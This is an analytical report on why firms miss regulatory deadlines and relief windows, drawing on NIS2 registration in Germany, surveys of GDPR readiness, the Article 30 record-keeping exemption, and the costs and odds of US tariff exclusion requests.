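# Why organizations miss procedural windows in new technology regulation

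## What a procedural window is and how firms miss one

A procedural window is a limited period in which a firm must act to comply with a rule, or may seek relief from it or permission under it. Regulation of new technology creates many of these windows. A law usually enters into force before its application date, when it starts to bind, and firms have the time in between to learn what it requires and prepare. Legislators often use a phase-in, a schedule under which different parts of the law take effect, or different groups of firms become subject to it, on different dates. Many laws also contain exemptions, which free a firm from a duty either automatically or after the firm applies for one.

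Many firms miss these windows. Germany's version of NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive, required about 29,000 companies and organizations to register with the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) by 6 March 2026, according to heise online's *The clock is ticking* (2026). In heise online's *BSI*, published on the day of the deadline, a spokesperson for the office said about 11,500 had registered. Firms also leave money unclaimed. Zwick (2021), in *The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity*, found that only 37% of the companies entitled to a refund for tax losses claimed it.

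### Kinds of window

Windows differ in what starts them and in what a firm loses by sitting still. Four kinds matter here.

- A fixed application date. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, has bound every firm it covers since 25 May 2018.
- A period for requesting relief. US importers of Chinese goods had three months to ask for a tariff exclusion, an exemption that lets a described product enter without an added tariff.
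- A permission that a firm needs before it acts. A US chipmaker cannot ship certain advanced processors to China until the Commerce Department has issued a licence.
- An incident clock, meaning a reporting deadline that starts when a firm learns of an event or classifies it. Under the German NIS2 law a firm has at most 24 hours to send its first report, according to MyBusinessFuture (2026), a trade site.

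A firm that ignores the date a rule starts to apply is in breach the next day. The date is known in advance, though legislators sometimes move it. In July 2026, for example, the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). A firm that ignores a relief period breaks no law but keeps paying, and a continuing cost is easier to overlook than a fine. A firm that needs permission chooses when to apply but then has to wait for the regulator, so it doesn't control much of the time that matters. With incident deadlines, nobody knows the starting date in advance, and the firm may start the clock itself by deciding that an event counts as an incident. It can do little beforehand except rehearse.

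### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the evidence on how firms handle these windows comes from four areas of law. The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and gave firms two years before it applied. It covers nearly any organization that handles personal data in the EU, and many elsewhere that sell to people in the EU, so the organizations affected ranged from banks to builders that had never dealt with a data regulator.

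In 2018, the United States put tariffs of 25% on many steel imports and 10% on many aluminium imports under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, and added further tariffs on Chinese goods under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. Importers could ask the Commerce Department to exclude a metal product and the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) to exclude a Chinese one. Tariffs are not technology regulation, but these exclusion windows are better documented than most relief windows, largely because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed the files several times.

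Export controls require firms to get a licence before they send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, unless a licence exception applies. In October 2022 the Commerce Department extended US controls to advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. As a result, chip designers, toolmakers and many of their suppliers had to apply for licences.

Finance has the longest record of phase-ins. After the 2008 crisis, regulators in the main financial centres required firms to post collateral on derivatives that do not pass through a clearing house. The rules covered the largest dealers from September 2016 and reached the smallest covered firms in 2022, after regulators postponed the last wave twice. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required an outside audit of listed companies' internal controls. Regulators repeatedly postponed this requirement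 for small companies until Congress exempted them in 2010.

### From hearing of a rule to using it

To use a procedural window, a firm has to complete up to seven steps. It must hear of the rule, see that the rule covers it, judge that acting is worthwhile, prepare, file correctly, get an answer in time, and use the result. A request for relief or a licence involves all seven. When a rule simply starts to apply on a set date, a firm may have nothing to file and no answer to wait for.

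Medicine has used the same device for some time. Scott and Glasziou (2012), in *Improving effectiveness of clinical medicine*, describe the route from published research to a patient's treatment as a "leaky pipe" with seven steps, from the doctor's awareness of the evidence to the patient's adherence to the plan. Mickan, Burls and Glasziou (2011), in *Patterns of 'leakage' in the utilisation of clinical guidelines*, reviewed 11 studies of 29 clinical recommendations and tracked doctors through four steps: awareness, agreement, adoption and adherence. They found losses at every step, and median adherence was 34%. The largest losses tended to come between adoption and adherence for drug recommendations, and between awareness and agreement for recommendations on the medical management of patients.

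No study seems to have followed one group of firms through all seven steps of a regulatory window, but there are figures for single steps. The UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2018* (DCMS, 2018) found that 38% of businesses had heard of the GDPR and that just over a quarter of those, or about one in ten of all businesses, had changed their operations because of it.

The best numbers on filing come from the metal tariffs. GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2020) counted over 106,000 requests between March 2018 and November 2019, of which Commerce rejected over 19,000, about 18%, for incorrect or incomplete information before deciding them. The rejection rate fell to 10% after Commerce replaced a general government comment website with a purpose-built portal, according to GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2021). The two sets of requests are not identical, and importers had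 a year's practice by 2019, so the portal may not explain the whole drop. Still, the drop suggests that the form, rather than the firms, caused a fair part of the filing losses.

Commerce missed its own time guidelines on about three quarters of the early requests and took more than a year to decide 841 of them. By June 2021 it was deciding more than 80% within the guidelines, but requests that domestic producers objected to still took 143 days on average, compared with about 45 days for those without objections.

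A late decision can use up most of the relief period. USTR made its exclusions for the last list of Chinese goods valid for 12 months and backdated them to September 2019, as GAO's *U.S.-China Trade* (2021) records, but it was still deciding requests in the summer of 2020. An importer whose request was approved in August 2020 could reclaim tariffs already paid but had only weeks of relief left. Even when Commerce approved exclusions from steel and aluminium tariffs, importers used only a small proportion of the approved quantities, according to GAO's *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs* (2023).

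If 80% of the firms that reach each of the seven steps pass it, only about 21% (0.8 to the seventh power) complete them all, even though no single step looks alarming. For 80% of firms to finish, the pass rate at each step would have to be about 97%. Making one step perfect and leaving the other six alone raises the share that finishes to only 26%. Janet Currie's *The Take Up of Social Benefits* (2004) reaches a similar conclusion from actual household benefit programmes, finding that removing individual barriers often changes little, so reformers have to address them together.

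The 21% figure is only illustrative, mainly because real steps are not independent. Multiplying the rates is always correct if each one counts only the firms that reached that step, but it can be wrong if the rates are measured across all firms. If a fifth of all firms would fail each step, 80% finish when it is the same fifth every time, but none finish five steps when it is a different fifth each time.

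A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose half of all firms are well organized and have a 95% chance of passing each step, while the other half are poorly organized and have a 65% chance. The average at each step is still 80%, but about 37% of firms finish, nearly all of them well organized. Because most of the poorly organized firms drop out earlier, about 92% of the firms that reach the seventh step pass it, which makes the process look healthier than it is to the officials who run it.

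If firms that fail a step can try once more with the same odds, 96% pass each step and about 75% finish. Commerce set no closing date for metal requests while its process ran, so an importer whose form was rejected could file again, though with a longer wait. An importer of Chinese goods who did not file until the fourth month had no such option. Much of the harm from a short window probably comes from losing the second try.

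### Four histories behind one blank

If an importer of pump parts paid the full tariff on Chinese goods throughout 2020, the customs record shows only the payment. At least four different sequences of events could have led to it.

The firm may have overlooked the window because nobody there knew that exclusions existed or that they covered its kind of product. It may have known about the window for months but started too late to finish collecting sales figures and product codes. It may have chosen not to apply because it thought the saving would not justify the work. Or it may have applied and been denied, as happened with about 46,000 of some 53,000 requests to USTR, or 87%. USTR's files record these denials, but tariff payments alone don't distinguish a firm that was denied from one that never heard of the process.

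Firms that overlook a window need a different remedy from firms that decide not to use it. Publicity helps the first kind, but not a firm that correctly judged it would be refused. The two are also hard to tell apart afterwards, partly because some firms don't fit neatly into either group. Zwick's tax study is the most useful evidence here. A simple comparison of costs and benefits could not explain why so few companies claimed their refunds, which counts against the idea that most had considered claiming and declined. Zwick then looked at cases where a company's tax preparer changed, died or moved away, and found that sophisticated preparers raised claim rates among small firms. That looks like overlooking, although a good preparer also makes a claim cheaper and safer to file, so some of the effect may be firms changing a decision they had already made.

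Other research on firms offers similar but inconclusive evidence. In *Why Do Small Businesses Rarely Claim Tax Credits for Offering Retirement Plans?*, Bloomfield blames low awareness, advisers who may not know about the credits, and burdensome procedure. *Firm Take-Up of a Corporate Income Tax Cut*, a study of Vietnam, repeats a list of reasons from earlier research and notes that they remain little studied. The list includes fear of audits, which would be a good reason to decline.

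The German NIS2 register does not record why firms registered late, so it cannot show whether they missed the deadline by accident or chose to wait. Over 4,000 of the 11,500 registrations arrived in the final week, which suggests that many more firms missed the deadline by only days. Others may have waited on purpose. After the deadline passed, the BSI wrote to industry associations that it now expected firms to finish by 31 July 2026. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) stresses that this was not a formal extension, but firms that had counted on leniency in March did get some.

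### Counting the firms that could have acted

Any claim that firms "miss" a window depends on take-up, the economists' term for the share of those entitled to something who claim it. The number entitled is usually the least reliable part of this calculation. Ko and Moffitt (2022), in *Take-up of Social Benefits*, explain why that number is hard to measure even for household benefits, where researchers have decades of survey data. Eligibility rules are more complicated than any survey can capture, and some leave the decision to an official's discretion. Most calculations also find people receiving a benefit for which they do not qualify on paper, which implies an error somewhere. Rationing can also lower take-up. Only 21% of those entitled to US housing assistance receive it, mainly because there are too few homes and vouchers.

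Firms are harder to count than households, as the Section 301 tariff exclusions show. Any importer of an excluded product could use the exclusion, whoever had asked for it, so USTR never needed a list of entitled firms. A firm that filed nothing may have been using an exclusion that a competitor requested, in which case it missed nothing. The number of requests doesn't show how many firms there were either, because each request covered a single product and one company filed more than 10,000. Product categories can be counted, and USTR said that fewer than half of those under the tariffs drew any request, but that figure cannot be converted into a share of firms. The tariffs also changed the population of importers while the process ran. US imports from China fell from $544 billion in 2018 to $455 billion in 2019, and an importer that had moved to a Vietnamese supplier no longer had anything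 to exclude.

Each firm has to judge for itself whether NIS2 covers it. The law applies to companies in listed sectors with at least 50 employees or more than €10 million in revenue. But the German version exempts a firm if the covered activity is negligible next to the rest of its business, as lawyers writing on Mondaq point out, and no business register records whether it is. A published estimate puts the number of affected companies at 29,500, of which about 39% had registered by the deadline. If one in five of the 29,500 could properly claim the exemption, the same number of registrations would be about 49% of the companies covered.

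Zwick's 37% is much more reliable than either, because he counted eligible firms from their tax returns, which record losses whether or not a firm claimed a refund.

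## How firms learned that GDPR applied to them

Nobody had a list of the firms that the GDPR covered. Firms did not have to register or file anything in the two years before it began to apply in May 2018, so regulators could not see which ones were preparing. Most of the evidence about that period comes from surveys, whose estimates of the share of firms that had complied or were about to range from 7% to 84%.

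### What the surveys asked

The most detailed survey is *The Race to GDPR* (2018). The Ponemon Institute, which surveys firms about privacy and security, conducted it, and the law firm McDermott Will & Emery paid for it. In February 2018 Ponemon approached 29,674 people in IT, security, legal, compliance and privacy departments in the United States and Europe, and it used 1,003 of the replies. It asked respondents when they expected their organization to be "satisfied with its efforts to be in compliance". Ten percent said before the application date, 42% said at the date, 40% said later and 8% did not know.

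The consultancy Capgemini surveyed executives at very large companies, and Netimperative's *85% of firms struggle to comply with GDPR by deadline* (2018) reported the result a week before the deadline. Security Magazine covered a study by Crowd Research Partners, and IBM also surveyed executives. MediaPost's *U.S. Firms More Ready For GDPR Than Euro Companies* describes a poll by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) and TrustArc, which sells privacy compliance services.

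| Source | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ponemon Institute | 1,003 staff, US and Europe | Expected to be satisfied with their efforts by the date | 52% |
| Netimperative on Capgemini | 1,000 executives at firms with over $1 billion in revenue, eight countries | Expected to be ready on time | 15% |
| Security Magazine on Crowd Research Partners | Organizations, number not given | Fully compliant already | 7% |
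| IBM | Executives | Expected to be fully compliant by the date | 36% |
| MediaPost on IAPP and TrustArc | US respondents in a poll of almost 500 | Expected to be compliant by the date | 84% |

The two surveys disagree partly because they asked different questions. Crowd Research Partners counted firms that had already finished, while Ponemon counted firms that expected to finish. Crowd Research Partners found that 7% had finished, 33% were well on their way, and 60% were at risk of missing the date. Only 10% of Ponemon's respondents thought they would finish early, which is not far from that 7%.

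The threshold for compliance matters even more. Capgemini found that 81% of British organizations were likely to miss the deadline, yet 55% expected to be "largely or completely compliant" by then. If both figures describe the same firms, about 19% expected to be completely compliant and another 36% largely so. Whether Britain looks like a failure or a modest success depends on whether "largely" compliant counts. Countries also differed on this looser measure, with 54% in Spain, 51% in Germany and 33% in Sweden.

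Ponemon's respondents also gave inconsistent answers. Although 52% expected to comply by the deadline, only 26% rated their confidence of doing so at seven or more out of ten, and only 35% had inventoried the European personal data they held. At least 17% of the whole sample therefore expected to comply on time without having listed that data, with three months left. A firm with one customer database could manage that, but it would have been difficult for most of these companies, since 76% of respondents rated the difficulty of the inventory at seven or more out of ten. The 52% figure seems to reflect what respondents planned more than what they thought likely.

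The surveys differ on whether American or European firms were better prepared. In the IAPP and TrustArc poll, American firms were more optimistic, and about a quarter of EU companies expected to be late. Ponemon found that 31% of its European respondents were confident of meeting the date, compared with 23% of the Americans, and that 43% of the Europeans had done an inventory, compared with 29% of the Americans. The IAPP is an association of privacy professionals, so it probably reaches American firms that already employ one, which would explain some of the 84%.

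### What the sponsors had to sell

Nearly all of these surveys came from companies that stood to gain from GDPR work. McDermott's press release ends by directing readers to the firm's own model GDPR policies and templates. The Ponemon questionnaire asked whether companies would hire outside counsel (46% said yes) and for which tasks, questions that double as market research for a law firm. According to Netimperative, Capgemini argued that customers who trust a company with their data spend up to 24% more. TrustArc's *GDPR Compliance Status* (2018), a June 2018 survey of 600 IT and legal professionals, called the expense "well worth the investment".

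A sponsor can profit from a survey without falsifying anything, because it chooses the questions and which answer goes in the headline. Capgemini's data could have supported either "half of British firms nearly there" or "85% not ready", but only the second gives an executive a reason to call a consultant.

Still, the sponsors' interest does not explain all the results. TrustArc also sponsored the survey with the most optimistic number in the table. McDermott led with the 40% of companies that would be late, when it could have led with the more alarming finding that three quarters lacked high confidence. Respondents also had a reason to sound prepared, because few employees like to tell a stranger that their company is about to break the law.

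The sampling is the larger problem, at least for Ponemon, the only one of the five to publish enough detail to check. Its response rate was 3.4%, and about a third of its respondents were technicians, who may not know when the company's lawyers expect to finish. Its figures also don't add up. Rejecting 146 of 1,256 returns leaves 1,110, but the final sample is 1,003. If all 107 missing respondents had expected to be late, the 52% would fall to 47%, and if all had expected to be on time, it would rise to 57%. That uncertainty is tolerable, but nobody can put similar limits on the effect of the 28,000 people who never replied.

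Ponemon also ended the survey for anyone who said their company was not subject to the GDPR, that they knew nothing about it, or that it would have no impact on them. The 52% is therefore a share of firms that had already heard of the law and thought it might concern them.

### Small firms, and perhaps the largest

Within that group, readiness varied with size. The share of respondents who expected to be satisfied by the date ran as follows.

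| Employees worldwide | Ready by the date | Approximate number of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 44% | 110 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 46% | 150 |
| 1,001 to 5,000 | 51% | 350 |
| 5,001 to 25,000 | 60% | 240 |
| 25,001 to 75,000 | 58% | 100 |
| Over 75,000 | 50% | 60 |

Ponemon called this an inverted U, and an article that IAPP published on the sponsors' behalf repeated that both the smallest and the largest firms lagged. The evidence that small firms lagged is fairly strong. The gap between 44% and 60% is 16 points, and the sampling error for groups of that size is about 11 points either way. The evidence that the largest firms lagged is much weaker, because the gap is 10 points and the error is about 14. A handful of different answers from the 60 or so largest firms would have eliminated that gap.

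A plausible explanation for the small firms is that much of the work costs about the same at any size of company. Somebody has to read the law, decide what it requires and find the data, and a firm of 50 has fewer people to spare than a firm of 5,000. Ponemon's budget figures fit this. Companies with more than 5,000 employees planned to spend about $352 per employee per year, while those with fewer than 500 planned to spend $3.61 million on average, which is over $7,200 per employee.

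It is hard to believe that an ordinary small business, such as a 50-person builder, set aside several million dollars for data protection. The small companies in the sample were presumably unusual, perhaps data-heavy firms with foreign customers, and even among these fewer than half expected to be ready. For small firms in general, 44% is probably far too high.

If the largest firms did lag, the likely reason is that they had many subsidiaries and systems to bring into line. In 2019 Mark Schreiber, a McDermott partner, named coordination across decentralized organizations as one of the harder remaining jobs, according to *Privacy professionals begin to look back at year one of the GDPR* (Chiavetta, 2019). *Are we there yet?* (Sirur, Nurse and Webb, 2018) reports interviews with 12 people, nearly all of whom had worked directly on compliance. Mapping a complex web of data was among the main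 difficulties they described, but interviewees from large organizations generally found compliance reasonable and doable.

### The firms outside the readiness surveys

The UK government's survey, in which 38% of businesses had heard of the GDPR, is the best check on the other surveys because DCMS, the department that commissioned it, had no service to sell. Interviewers questioned 1,519 businesses between October and December 2017, and the answers were weighted to represent British firms with at least two employees, outside farming. Like the others, the survey relies on what people say about their own firms. But interviewers asked whether firms had heard of the law and whether they had changed anything, which are easier questions to answer truthfully than when a firm will comply.

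Awareness of GDPR rose with firm size, from 31% of firms with two to nine employees to 49% of those with 10 to 49, 66% of those with 50 to 249, and 80% of those with 250 or more. Among firms that had heard of the law, 48% of medium-sized ones and 55% of large ones had changed something in response. Multiplying the two rates gives about 32% of all medium-sized firms and 44% of all large ones, half a year before GDPR began to apply. Awareness and action were highest in the top bracket, but that bracket includes every firm with 250 or more employees, so the survey could not show whether firms of 75,000 had trouble.

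The two surveys also agree about sectors, which is reassuring because they have little else in common. In Britain, awareness was highest in finance and insurance, at 79%, and lowest in construction, at 25%. Among firms that were aware, 54% in finance and insurance had acted, compared with 13% in retail and wholesale, the lowest share of any sector. In Ponemon's survey, expected readiness ranged from 63% in financial services to 43% in retail. Banks and insurers already had compliance departments and a supervisor who wrote to them regularly, while most shops had neither, though many held customers' names, addresses and purchase histories.

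Awareness and action also varied with the priority senior managers gave cyber security. Where it was high, 43% of businesses had heard of the GDPR and 29% of those had acted. Where it was low, the figures were 23% and 15%. This means about 12% of firms in the first group had both heard of the GDPR and acted, compared with 3% in the second. Firm size surely explains some of this difference too, since bigger firms worry more about security. But the pattern fits the idea that a firm hears of a rule through someone already looking out for that kind of news.

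By 2019, 88% of Britain's micro and small businesses had heard of the GDPR, but relatively few knew about its fines or the duty to report breaches, which has a 72-hour limit for serious ones. So most small firms first heard of the law around or after the date it began to apply to them.

### Why two years was not enough

Firms formally had 25 months to prepare for GDPR, but a firm could start preparing only once somebody there had heard of the law and seen that it mattered. When DCMS surveyed businesses about a year and a half after adoption, 62% had not heard of it. Those firms had less than eight months left, and many had much less.

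There is little sign that awareness of the GDPR grew steadily as the deadline approached. Sirur and colleagues cite a Finnish study from early 2014, when the GDPR was still a proposal, in which 43% of organizations responsible for personal data knew of it and 31% were willing to act. The British figure almost four years later was lower. Sirur and colleagues point out that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the Finnish study covered only organizations likely to be responsible for personal data, while the British survey covered all kinds of business.

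One reason firms learned late may be that the GDPR's duties all took effect on a single day. The regulation set no earlier date by which a firm had to appoint someone, list its data or write to a regulator, so a firm that did nothing in 2016 and 2017 had no missed deadline to alert it that the law applied and that it was falling behind.

All of Ponemon's respondents had at least some knowledge of the GDPR, but 47% said their organization did not understand what it had to do. Part of the difficulty was the text, which often requires "appropriate" measures without listing them. Sirur and colleagues found that large firms saw this wording as flexible while smaller ones found it unclear. Small firms that specialized in security coped about as well as large ones, but other small firms spent considerable effort working out what they had to do. One interviewee, a telecoms executive and consultant,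 said that people with limited capacity look at the size of the thing and "can default to not doing it".

A firm that has heard of the GDPR and suspects that it is covered, but has put off finding out, is hard to classify as either overlooking the rule or choosing to ignore it. It has not weighed the cost of complying against the risk of a fine and chosen the risk. A survey would record it as aware of the law, while a regulator who found it in 2019 would see a firm that had done nothing.

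Firms that did start often began with appointing a data protection officer, the person who oversees compliance. This was the least difficult duty on Ponemon's list, and only 8% rated it hard. Of the respondents who said that their organization understood the requirements, 92% reported that it was appointing an officer, but only 62% reported that it was assessing its ability to comply. The GDPR requires an officer only for some organizations, chiefly public bodies and those whose core business involves large-scale monitoring or sensitive data. Many companies were probably appointing an officer they did not need before they had begun the necessary inventory.

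Some companies outside the EU knew that the GDPR applied to them but were wrong about which parts did. Schreiber told Chiavetta's audience of privacy professionals that these companies believed they could name a representative in the EU instead of a data protection officer because they had no European office.

Firms were often unclear about who was responsible for GDPR compliance. When Ponemon asked who controlled the GDPR budget, 35% said that no one person did, and 39% of companies had not allocated a budget. Only 37% of respondents said that senior leaders and the board were fully aware of the company's compliance status. Sirur and colleagues' interviewees in organizations without a security focus said the work had begun largely because they had pushed for it. Companies without such a person presumably started later or not at all.

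When Ponemon asked respondents to name the three main barriers, 64% chose the need for comprehensive changes to business practices and 55% chose too little time. The law had been public for 22 months by then. Firms that were short of time may have needed more than two years to do the work, or they may have started only a few months earlier. Ponemon did not ask when they started. Fewer respondents complained about budgets for staff (36%) or technology (36%).

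Nearly 19% of the executives Capgemini surveyed, at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, said that being ready for GDPR was not a priority. A few firms may have expected a postponement, as banks and fund managers had learned to do with financial rules, but none came. Others may have guessed in 2017 that regulators would start gently, which was roughly right for the first year. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and 72% of Ponemon's respondents put penalties among their top concerns. But the early fines that Thomson Reuters (2019) lists include €20,000 for a German social network that had failed to secure its users' data and €5,280 for an Austrian betting café with unlawful video surveillance.

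### One year on

Thomson Reuters found companies still struggling to comply a year after GDPR took effect, despite two years' notice. Schreiber expected half of the covered companies to still be working on compliance and thought this would continue for another couple of years. He is a lawyer who sells compliance work, so his estimate deserves some suspicion. In a 2019 follow-up survey sponsored by McDermott Will & Emery, 29% of Chinese respondents and 32% of Japanese respondents said they fully complied. The share was more than ten points higher among Western companies.

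If the Western lead was only a little over ten points, the percentage of Western firms that were fully compliant was in the low 40s. A year earlier, 52% of a similar sample had expected to be satisfied with their efforts by May 2018. The questions differ, and "fully compliant" is the stricter test. But the comparison, like the confidence scores, suggests that a good share of the 52% were late.

### An exemption that looks bigger than it is

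Firms can also wrongly believe they are exempt from a requirement. Article 30 of the GDPR requires an organization to keep a written record of what personal data it uses, for what purpose, whom it shares the data with and how long it keeps them. Article 30(5) exempts organizations with fewer than 250 employees, but with conditions. Nearly every company in Europe is below that threshold, and a busy owner could easily miss the conditions.

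The same sentence removes the exemption if the processing is likely to pose a risk to people's rights and freedoms, is not occasional, or includes sensitive data such as health information or criminal records. The text joins these conditions with "or", so any one of them is enough.

A joinery with 12 employees runs a payroll every month, which is not occasional processing. It keeps sick notes, which are health data. It also holds the names and addresses of households that have ordered kitchens, and adds to them every week. Although it has far fewer than 250 employees, it must still keep records of at least those activities. Probably few, if any, trading businesses with staff are fully exempt. A company that processes personal data only occasionally, and never about its own employees, might qualify, but there are probably not many of them.

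The exemption can therefore lead a small firm to miss its duty even after looking up Article 30. A firm that finds the number 250 may keep no records, just like a firm that has never heard of the article, but believe that it has checked. Telling more firms about the exemption would make this mistake more common. Ponemon's survey provides little evidence of how often this happens, since 89% of its respondents worked for organizations with 500 people or more. In that survey, 59% of European respondents saw a high risk of regulatory action if they failed to keep such records, against 36% of Americans.

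The EU is close to changing the rule. In 2025 the European Commission proposed Omnibus IV, a package that would cut paperwork across several laws and create a category of "small mid-caps" for companies that have outgrown the usual definition of a small or medium-sized business. The Commission set the limits at 750 employees and €150 million in turnover. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, raised them to 1,000 employees and €200 million, according to První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026). Cyprus News Agency's *Συμφωνία Συμβουλίου ΕΕ* reported their provisional deal on 9 June 2026, and Parliament approved it in late November. As of 27 November the Council still had to adopt it formally, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026), so the old rule still applies.

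*EU Votes GDPR Records Exemption for Firms Under 1,000 Staff* (Touil, 2026) reports that the new exemption would free firms with fewer than 1,000 staff from keeping the Article 30 record unless their processing is high risk. The change in the conditions matters more than the higher headcount limit. The Commission estimated that its original limits would bring almost 38,000 companies into the new category. The millions of firms already under 250 employees would gain far more, because regular processing, such as a joinery's payroll, would no longer disqualify them.

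An exempt firm would still have to decide whether anything it does is high risk, and for that it would have to know what data it holds, so the exemption may save less work than it seems to. In Ponemon's survey, 23% of respondents rated keeping the records as difficult, against 76% for the data inventory behind them. An Article 30 record is largely that inventory written down. První zprávy adds that the GDPR's basic obligations stay in place, and a firm cannot meet several of them, such as telling a customer what it knows about him, without some idea of where its data are. A firm that takes the exemption to mean freedom from the GDPR will be in breach of these obligations.

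## Deciding whether to apply for tariff relief

Most firms that prepared late for the GDPR had received no bill or letter to alert them, but a firm that owes a new tariff finds out when its next shipment arrives. It has to decide whether to apply for relief, which costs money and may not succeed.

### Who pays, and when the bill becomes final

To bring goods into the United States, someone must file an entry with US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) declaring the goods' value, origin and product code, and deposit the estimated duty. *Trump’s Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?* (James, 2026) describes the importer of record as the business legally responsible for that duty. This is often, but not always, the firm that wanted the goods. A shop that buys from an American wholesaler is not the importer of record, even if the wholesaler adds the whole tariff to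 the price. When a small firm orders parcels from abroad, the courier may be the importer of record. CBP refunds the importer of record, so a firm further down the chain cannot reclaim the tariff from CBP.

The deposit is provisional. CBP usually liquidates the entry, or makes its final calculation of the duty, about ten months after the goods arrive. CBP can reopen that calculation for another 90 days, and the importer has 180 days to protest, according to JD Supra's *International Trade Judge Orders Tariff Refunds*. After that, the amount normally stands.

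Suppose a firm imports $100,000 of Chinese pump parts in March and deposits a 25% tariff, or $25,000. CBP liquidates the entry the following January. If the government excludes pump parts from the tariff before liquidation, the firm can correct its entry and get the money back. If the exclusion comes later, the firm has until about July to protest. Some importers with valid exclusions lost their refunds because they missed the protest deadline.

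### What USTR asked for

USTR imposed its Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods in four lists between July 2018 and September 2019, and opened a three-month window for exclusion requests on each. List 3 was the largest, covering about $200 billion of imports. Its tariff began in September 2018, but USTR accepted no exclusion requests until 30 June 2019, so importers paid the tariff for nine months before they could request relief.

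In each request, the firm had to describe one product in detail, give its ten-digit product code, supply revenue and sales data, and argue its case on the factors USTR had published. The two most important factors were whether the product was available outside China and whether the tariff would cause severe economic harm. Anyone could comment within 14 days, so an American manufacturer could say that it made the same part. The applicant then had seven days to reply. USTR set itself no deadline for deciding, and on List 3 it took nearly five months on average to publish a decision. Yan (2025) points out in *The Informational Value of Lobbying in the Tariff Exclusion Process* that firms had no formal appeal if their requests were denied.

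The economists Davin Chor, Matthew Grant and Bingjing Li collected all the requests. Xie's *Exclusions for Sale?* (2025) summarizes their work and reports 52,746 requests from 4,771 entities. (Yan counts 4,575 companies, probably because Yan groups subsidiaries under their parents.) USTR denied 87% of the requests, mainly because the firms had not shown severe economic harm.

Fewer than half of the product categories drew any requests. GAO found that those categories averaged 12 requests each, but most drew fewer than three, and two drew more than 3,000 each.

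USTR had no list of the firms that could have requested relief, so any estimate of the share that did is rough. About 330,000 importers paid the separate tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in 2026, and those tariffs covered many more countries. If only a tenth as many firms had imported listed goods from China, about one in seven of them would have filed a request.

### When a request pays for itself

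A firm should apply if the chance of success multiplied by the duty it would save is greater than the cost of applying. The duty saved is the value of its imports times the tariff rate times the years of relief, so the break-even import value is

cost ÷ (chance of success × tariff rate × years of relief).

At the overall success rate of 12.9%, a firm that spends $10,000 to apply for one year of relief from a 25% tariff breaks even if it imports about $310,000 of the product a year ($10,000 ÷ (0.129 × 0.25 × 1)). A firm that imports $200,000 would save $50,000 if it won, but its expected saving is only $6,450, so applying is not worth the cost.

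The $10,000 cost is an assumption, and the break-even import value depends heavily on it, rising by about $31 for each dollar of cost. USTR first estimated that the paperwork would take an hour, then raised its estimate to two, and critics called both figures too low. At two hours and $100 an hour, the break-even value is only $6,200, and nearly every commercial importer should have applied. The critics' case is stronger, because two hours might be enough to fill in the form only if the firm already has the answers. It also has to find the right code, assemble its sales figures, look for suppliers outside China before it can report that there are none, and watch for objections, which it has a week to answer.

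Approval rates also varied greatly by list. The table below keeps the $10,000 cost and combines Yan's approval rates with the tariff rates and relief periods that GAO reports. For Lists 1 and 2, where relief periods varied, it uses the shortest.

| List | Approval rate | Duty saved, as a share of one year's imports | Break-even annual imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% | $81,000 |
| 2 | 37% | 50% | $53,000 |
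| 3 | 5% | 36% | $555,000 |
| 4A | 7% | 11% | $1.4 million |

An importer of a List 4A product therefore needed about 26 times as much trade as an importer of a List 2 product to justify filing the same form. Firms did not know these odds when they applied. USTR granted its first exclusions in December 2018, after the List 1 window had closed, so List 1 applicants had to guess their chances. List 3 applicants could look at some earlier decisions, but these were misleading, because about one in three List 1 requests succeeded, compared with one in twenty on List 3. Some of the 30,000 List 3 requests were probably not worth the effort, and firms filed them because they overestimated their chances.

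The overall rate is also an average over requests, including the 10,000 or more from a single company. If USTR had denied all of those, everyone else's success rate would have been about 16%, which lowers the break-even value to about $250,000.

Importers as a group gained much more from the process than they spent on it. GAO estimated that exclusions saved them about $14 billion in tariffs by the end of 2020. Even at $10,000 each, all 53,000 requests would have cost about $530 million. But some of the savings went to firms that had not paid for a request.

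### Leaving the work to a competitor

Because an exclusion covered every importer of the product, firms had reason to share the work or leave it to others. If ten firms each import $100,000 of the same pump part a year, a 12.9% chance of avoiding a 25% tariff gives each an expected saving of $3,225, so none of them will spend $10,000 on a request. Their combined expected saving is $32,250, which makes one shared request well worth filing. USTR accepted requests from trade associations, so small importers could split the cost that way. To do so, they would have to know of each other and agree on a product description, and a member that has already moved its purchasing to Vietnam may prefer that its rivals keep paying the tariff.

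Free-riding can make sense even for a firm large enough to apply alone, if a competitor is certain to file for the same product. If USTR would decide both requests the same way, a second request adds nothing. If it decided each one independently, a second request would raise the chance that at least one succeeds from 12.9% to 24.1%, and the second firm would break even at about $356,000 of imports. GAO found inconsistencies in how USTR reviewed requests, so a second request was probably worth something, though less than the first.

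Free-riding may explain only some of the categories that drew no request. The average List 3 category contained about $35 million of imports a year. Even at that list's poor odds, a request costing $10,000 to exempt all of those imports would have had an expected value of more than $600,000. But a few huge categories pull up the average, and USTR could grant an exclusion for one narrowly described item within a category. Chor and his co-authors found that the categories with successful requests fell into two clusters, one almost fully exempt and the other hardly exempt at all. In some categories without requests, no importer may have had a good enough case, and in others every importer may have been waiting for someone else to file. We can't tell which from the files, because they contain only the requests that firms made.

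### What professional help was worth

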